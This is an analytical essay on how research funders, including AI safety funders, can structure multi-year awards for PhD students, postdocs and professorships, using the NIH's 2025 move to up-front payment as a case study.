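The Open Phil and Buterin fellowships promised support for most or all of a degree, while most project grants promise a year or two. Several designs fall in between, and they differ most in how much the funder must pay even if it changes its mind.

### Paying at the start, or promising to pay

If a student costs $100,000 a year, a funder that front-loads a five-year PhD pays $500,000 at the start. The department can then admit the student without a backstop. But the funder can't move the money to a better project later, and the agreement has to cover what happens if the student leaves. If one student in five left after two years, the unspent money would average $60,000 per award. The university could return it or use it for another student in the group.

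The funder could instead sign a binding promise to fund five years and pay once a year. It would pay only while the student was enrolled, and it could raise the payments when the department raised its stipend. It would also earn interest on the money it had not yet paid out, so at 4 percent it would need to set aside about $463,000 instead of $500,000.

However, a funder can keep a binding promise only if it still has the money, as Kettnaker found when the FTX Future Fund collapsed. A funder could remove most of this risk by putting the money in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it on schedule.

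Schmidt Sciences' yearly gifts usually offer neither kind of security. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's FAQ for the multi-agent call, Schmidt Sciences says these gifts benefit both sides because it can quickly adapt the terms to local conditions. That flexibility may help with a project's budget, but it doesn't help a department decide whether to admit a student.

### What $3 million a year buys

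Suppose a funder has $3 million a year for PhD students who each cost $100,000 a year. It can make 15 two-year awards a year or 6 front-loaded five-year awards. From the fifth year on, either program supports 30 students at a time (15 × 2 or 6 × 5).

But if the funder wants its students to finish five-year degrees, either program has room for only six new students a year. Most of the 15 two-year awards made each year have to go to students it already supports. Shorter awards make room for more newcomers only if some existing students lose their funding or find it elsewhere.

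The programs differ much more in their first few years. The table shows how many students each would support, including an existing two-year program that switches to five-year awards.

| Year | New program, two-year awards | New program, five-year awards | Existing program that switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

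The existing program falls from 30 students to 12 before it recovers. Over four years, it pays for 45 fewer student-years, worth $4.5 million, than it would have without the switch. Universities hold that money for later years of the same degrees. But a funder who thinks the next three years matter most would be buying less research in those years.

An extra $4.5 million spread over the four years would prevent the drop. A funder with a growing budget can therefore switch more easily than one with a flat budget, because it can use the new money for long awards. Coefficient Giving's budget is growing quickly, so it is unusually well placed to do this.

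Paying yearly doesn't avoid the problem. The funder could take on 30 students in the first year and promise each of them five years of funding, but it would then have nothing for new students until the sixth year. If it took on six a year instead, it would have $6 million left over from the first four years, which it would need in reserve to keep its promises. This would cost about as much as front-loading, but the funder would hold the money.

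The two-year program also gives the funder more chances to change whom it funds. Suppose, as in the earlier break-even example, that a fifth of students do weak research and a review after two years identifies three-quarters of them. With six new students a year, the review would free about $270,000 a year, or 9 percent of the budget. The funder would have to weigh these savings against the cost of the applications and the loss of good students.

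### The NIH's move to up-front payment

If a funder already makes five-year awards and pays them yearly, switching to front-loading cuts the number of new awards even more sharply. In the example, $2.4 million of the $3 million would go to existing students, and the remaining $600,000 would fund one front-loaded award instead of the first year of six awards paid yearly. The NIH partly made this kind of switch in 2025.

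The NIH traditionally paid for its multi-year grants 12 months at a time. It had "no legal obligation" to pay for the next year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). Jeremy Berg, who used to direct one of the NIH's institutes, reports in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (2026) that the agency did so 98 to 99 percent of the time. He estimates that about three-quarters of each year's grant money is already committed when the year begins.

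In summer 2025, the NIH began requiring full up-front payment for half of its remaining awards that year, according to The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025*. The agency argued that this would eventually free more of each year's budget for new projects, because fewer old ones would still need paying. In the meantime, Berg notes, paying for a four-year grant up front uses money that could have started three others.

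NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) gives the results for research project grants, the agency's main type of grant, from October 2024 through September 2025.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 55,418 | 62,592 |
| New and renewed awards | 10,265 | 8,161 |
| Success rate | 18.5% | 13.0% |
| Average size | $620,265 | $675,426 |

The success rate fell by 5.5 percentage points, partly because more people applied. If the number of applications had stayed at its 2024 level, the 2025 awards would have given a success rate of 14.7 percent, so the drop in awards accounts for 3.8 points of the fall.

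Up-front payment probably caused most of the drop in awards. By Berg's figures, the NIH committed about $1 billion more to the later years of grants than it did in 2024. That money would have paid for about 1,500 awards of the average 2025 size, while the number of awards fell by 2,104. This estimate is rough because grants vary so much in size. The NIH says only that up-front payment was likely part of the cause.

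The grant success rate fell by seven percentage points both for researchers who had earned their graduate degree within the past ten years (from 26 to 19 percent) and for established investigators (from 27 to 20 percent), according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a summary from an association of nursing leaders.

In fiscal 2026, Congress capped up-front awards at the 2025 level, and the NIH spent about $1.9 billion on them, close to the $2.1 billion of the year before. Even so, the number of new and renewed grants of all types recovered to within 2 percent of the 2024 level after falling 19 percent in 2025, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from the AAMC, the association of American medical schools.

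This fits the budget example, because grants paid in full in 2025 needed no more money in 2026. In January, Berg had predicted that those savings would fund about 615 extra grants, but that continuing to pay up front would mean about 970 fewer. The net loss would be about 4 percent of the 9,136 grants his model otherwise expected. His prediction and the AAMC's count cover different types of grant and use different baselines, so their close match may be partly luck.

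The NIH also put more of its up-front money into small two-year grants called R21s. The AAMC estimates that their share rose to 30 percent in 2026, from 18 percent. Prepaying a two-year grant displaces only one other grant of the same size, which makes the transition easier.

A funder can also decide which researchers lose out when it changes how its awards are designed. The Trump administration prioritized early-career researchers, and a record 1,648 of them won R01s or equivalent grants in fiscal 2026, 25 percent above the ten-year average, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026).

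Berg doubts that up-front payment helped researchers much, since they nearly always received funding for the later years anyway. He thinks it also weakens oversight, although the AAMC says recipients must still file yearly progress reports. He suspects that the administration, which proposed the policy alongside a 40 percent budget cut, mainly wanted to shrink research spending. He estimates that a 4 percent larger budget would have avoided the loss of grants.

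The NIH ended fewer than six grants midway in the 13 years before January 2025, but that record was a poor guide to the risk of cancellation. By April 10, 2026, its parent department had terminated 1,392 NIH awards with $539 million still unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Funding the awards in full up front wouldn't necessarily have saved them, because the Treasury holds the money until the university spends it. A foundation that transfers cash to the university gives much better protection.

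The NIH changed when it paid for grants but kept their length the same. An AI safety funder that moved from two-year to five-year awards would permanently go from 15 awards a year to 6, so its published success rate could stay low, although its students would need to win only once.

### Renewal with a year's notice

A funder that wants to be able to end a grant early can promise the grantee long notice. In the EA Forum exchange that Carey began, S.E. Montgomery suggested longer grants that either side could end after a notice period, as with many jobs.

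For a PhD, the funder could commit two years at the start and then decide each year whether to add another. The student would always have at least a year's warning before funding ended. A student who passed all three reviews would have funding for all five years by the end of the third. If each review had a 95 percent pass rate, 86 percent of students would pass all three.

A funder can give a project a year's notice before ending its funding in either of two ways. It can review the project after two years and fund a third year whatever the result, which costs $100,000 for each student it drops. Or it can review after one year and, if the review is unfavorable, stop funding at the end of the second, which costs nothing extra but gives reviewers half as much research to judge.

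*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* calls for at least two years of funding, with evaluations at 6 and 12 months. The essay was prompted by interviews with senior people in AI assurance (the testing and checking of AI systems). Like Montgomery, it argues that shorter funding deters experienced people. Its model is the focused research organization, a nonprofit set up to solve one technical problem, which can have up to five years of secured funding and still face checks along the way.

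The essay is about organizations, but its design could work for postdocs if the funder gave notice before ending an award after a failed evaluation. If the funder could stop paying immediately after the six-month evaluation, it would be committing to only six months of funding, even if the award letter stated a longer term.

Funders can also offer a bigger reward for passing a review. José Luis Ricón's blog post *Fund People, not Projects V* (Nintil, 2021) proposes a "research program grant." The researcher sets out a plan longer than five years and receives funding for the first part. If that part succeeds, the researcher is guaranteed funding for the next five years. The reviewers know the whole plan from the start.

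Ricón gives the example of a biologist who spends five years developing a cheaper way to measure chemical marks on DNA, then uses it to build better estimates of biological age. The cheaper tool alone wouldn't impress new reviewers, so under ordinary grants the biologist might choose a safer project. An AI safety group that needs two years to build a test environment before running its main experiments has a similar problem.

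Ricón is otherwise skeptical of long awards. He can't think of a long project that nobody could have assessed along the way, and he thinks a series of shorter grants tied to milestones could have most of the same benefits. Shorter grants may work for the research, but a student also needs the next grant to arrive on time. Ricón quotes an NSF-funded professor who complained that even successful renewals often came too late to pay the student working on the project.

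Grantees also need to know when a decision will come and what it depends on. JJ Hepburn, who has applied for AI safety grants, wrote on the EA Forum that certainty matters more than speed, and that a decision five days late is worse than a long wait he had planned for. In the Carey exchange, a grantee wrote that few people funded by Open Philanthropy knew how to get more funding or when they would hear back. Funders could easily publish a renewal date and a short list of criteria.

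### A fellowship that dropped its review

Oxford's Schmidt AI in Science fellowships, for researchers who apply AI to the sciences, used to last one year with a possible second. Six months in, fellows had to report on their research and training and propose a plan for the second year. Their supervisor and AI mentor each added a statement of up to a page. The program's leaders assessed the reports and made recommendations to a committee, according to the University of Oxford's *Renewals Process*. Starting with the 2025 cohort, all fellowships automatically last two years.

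Oxford doesn't give a reason, but the old system required a lot from fellows after only six months of work. A fellow who was turned down had less than six months left to find another job.

The earlier break-even formula roughly shows when such a review is worthwhile. Suppose the second year costs $100,000, each review costs $5,000 in people's time, a tenth of good fellows leave because of the uncertainty, and replacing each one costs $100,000. If reviewers catch three-quarters of the weak projects, the review pays for itself only when more than 18 percent of projects are weak. If they catch half, which seems more realistic after six months, the threshold rises to 25 percent. A selective fellowship probably has a smaller share of weak projects than that.

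### Tapers and monthly grants

A tapered award guarantees a smaller sum after the main period. One participant in the Carey exchange suggested that a funder who gives $1 million for one year could automatically give $200,000 for the next, so that the organization would always have money to wind down.

A fifth of a year's budget lasts only about ten weeks at full spending. A research group would need half a year's budget to match the six-month reserve in the earlier bridge funding example. For a student on a two-year award, a taper of that size adds $50,000, so the $3 million budget would fund 12 awards a year instead of 15. The funder could reduce the cost by counting the taper toward the next award when it renews. If it renewed 70 percent of awards, the taper would cost an average of $15,000 per award.

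Howard Hughes investigators had a far more generous taper. If the institute didn't renew them, they got two more years of funding. A PhD student who loses funding after three years could use two more years to finish.

Austin Chen proposed monthly grants that recur by default. The funder and grantee roughly agree on what the work should produce, the grantee sends regular updates, and the money continues until the funder decides to stop. Chen compared this to ordinary American employment. Carey agreed that people with such jobs are more likely to have an income several years later than people who must reapply for funding.

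Whether a monthly grant is likely to outlast a renewable two-year grant depends on how often the funder stops. If a monthly grant has a 1 percent chance of ending each month, it has a 55 percent chance of lasting five years. That is slightly better than the 49 percent chance that a two-year grant is renewed twice, if each renewal has a 70 percent chance. But the funder of a monthly grant commits to only one month at a time. Universities enroll students by the term and hire postdocs by the year, so a department would have to guarantee nearly all of the money itself. Monthly grants suit independent researchers, who don't need such a guarantee from an employer.

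### A pool that pays when a grant lapses

Funders could insure PhD students against losing their funding instead of making every award longer. James Herbert hinted at this in the Carey exchange when he suggested "a Basefund but for employment." Basefund was set up to help people who have given to charity and later fall into financial hardship. Herbert didn't work out the details, but a version for PhD students could pay for the rest of a degree if the student's grant ended without a replacement.

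As in the earlier example of two-year grants with a 70 percent chance of renewal, a student has a 30 percent chance of needing the pool for three years and a 21 percent chance of needing it for one. At $100,000 a year:

average cost = 0.30 × $300,000 + 0.21 × $100,000 = $111,000

That is 22 percent of the cost of the degree. With a 90 percent chance of renewal, the average falls to $39,000.

A pool covering 30 new students would pay out about $3.3 million on average, and a reserve of about $4.5 million would be enough about 95 percent of the time. Funding the same students in full up front would cost $15 million. If all the students depended on one funder, they could all lose funding after two years, and the pool would then owe $9 million. The pool should therefore cover students with many different funders and keep its money separate from those funders' money.

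With insurance, a funder may find it easier to drop a student because somebody else will pay, and a PI may put less effort into finding the next grant. To limit these effects, the pool could charge more to funders with poor renewal records and ask the department to cover the first term after a grant ends.

In return, a funder could stop supporting a project without ending a student's degree. The pool could support the student under another adviser, and the funder could spend its own money on something better. Funders would keep much of the freedom Chen wanted them to have.

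### Awards that move, and shared professorships

If an Alignment Project award could move with the lead researcher, a junior professor who found a permanent job elsewhere could keep the project going. Students and postdocs who stayed behind could still lose their pay, so the agreement should separate that pay from the research budget. The professor could then take the research budget, and each student could keep a stipend at the university of their choice.

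If a postdoc can leave and take the award money, a university has less reason to contribute its own resources, such as equipment or a longer contract. A notice period of a few months would help.

In the Carey exchange, a commenter called rime proposed funding people rather than projects, through a multi-year basic income for motivated altruists. Rime argued that people now have to choose work they can explain to funders, and that if one project in ten is excellent and, independently, one in ten is easy to explain, only one in a hundred is both. Aaron Scher suggested a milder version, three-year grants with permission to change topic. Funding a person doesn't determine how long the award should last, since, as Ricón points out, a funder could support a person for one year or a project for twenty.

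A donor can also share the cost of a professorship with a university by paying for the first few years. At the earlier figure of $225,000 a year for a senior professor's salary and benefits, five years would cost the donor about $1.1 million. The university would pay about $6.75 million over the remaining 30 years of a 35-year career. Endowing the same post would cost the donor $5 million at the start.

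As with a start-up package, the gift may only save the department money it would have spent anyway. If the department is hiring early to replace a professor who retires in five years, the gift adds five years of a professor's work, not 35. The donor could ask the university to commit to employing more professors in total, and to search again in the same field if the person hired doesn't get tenure.

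### Matching the design to the post

The table compares the designs for one five-year PhD at $100,000 a year, except in the last row, which is for a professorship.

| Design | What the funder promises | When the funder can stop | What a university can offer | Funder's commitment at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-loading | Five years, paid at once | Only if the terms allow | A full PhD | $500,000 |
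| Binding yearly payments | Five years, paid yearly | Only if the terms allow | A full PhD, if the funder stays solvent | $500,000 |
| Renewal with a year's notice | Two years, extended yearly | A year after a failed review | Two years, then a year at a time | $200,000 |
| Taper | Two years, then half a year's money | After two years | Two years and time to find other work | $250,000 |
| Recurring monthly grant | One month | Any month | Almost nothing without a backstop | About $8,300 |
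| Guarantee pool | The rest of the degree if a grant lapses | Not once the student enrolls | A full PhD, while the reserve lasts | $111,000 on average, plus the grants |
| Portable award | Same as the award it is based on | Same as the award it is based on | A post that may end if the person moves | Same as the award it is based on |
| Shared faculty line | Five years of salary | After five years | A tenure-track post | About $1.1 million |

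For PhD students, a binding promise with yearly payments works best if the funder is large and keeps the money in reserve. It covers the whole degree, rises with stipends, and stops if the student leaves. The promise should start when the student enrolls, so that the admissions round doesn't use up part of the funded period. Front-loading is better when the funder might not survive five years. A fund with $3 million a year could make only a few binding promises, and would help more students by paying into a guarantee pool with other funders.

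For a postdoc, two or three years of guaranteed funding, counted from the day they start, would cover most contracts. A renewal decision at least six months before the funding ends would leave time to look for another job. A funder unsure about the project could add a period of gradually decreasing funding instead of an early review. Paying the award upfront makes sense mainly where the university can't advertise a post without all of the money.

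A grant of a few years cannot replace a university's own commitment to a professorship, so a donor's money is most useful when it helps the university make that commitment sooner. A donor can do this by sharing the cost of a faculty position, if the university agrees in writing to take over the salary. The new professor would also need a start-up package, part of which could pay for a first PhD student from enrollment to graduation.
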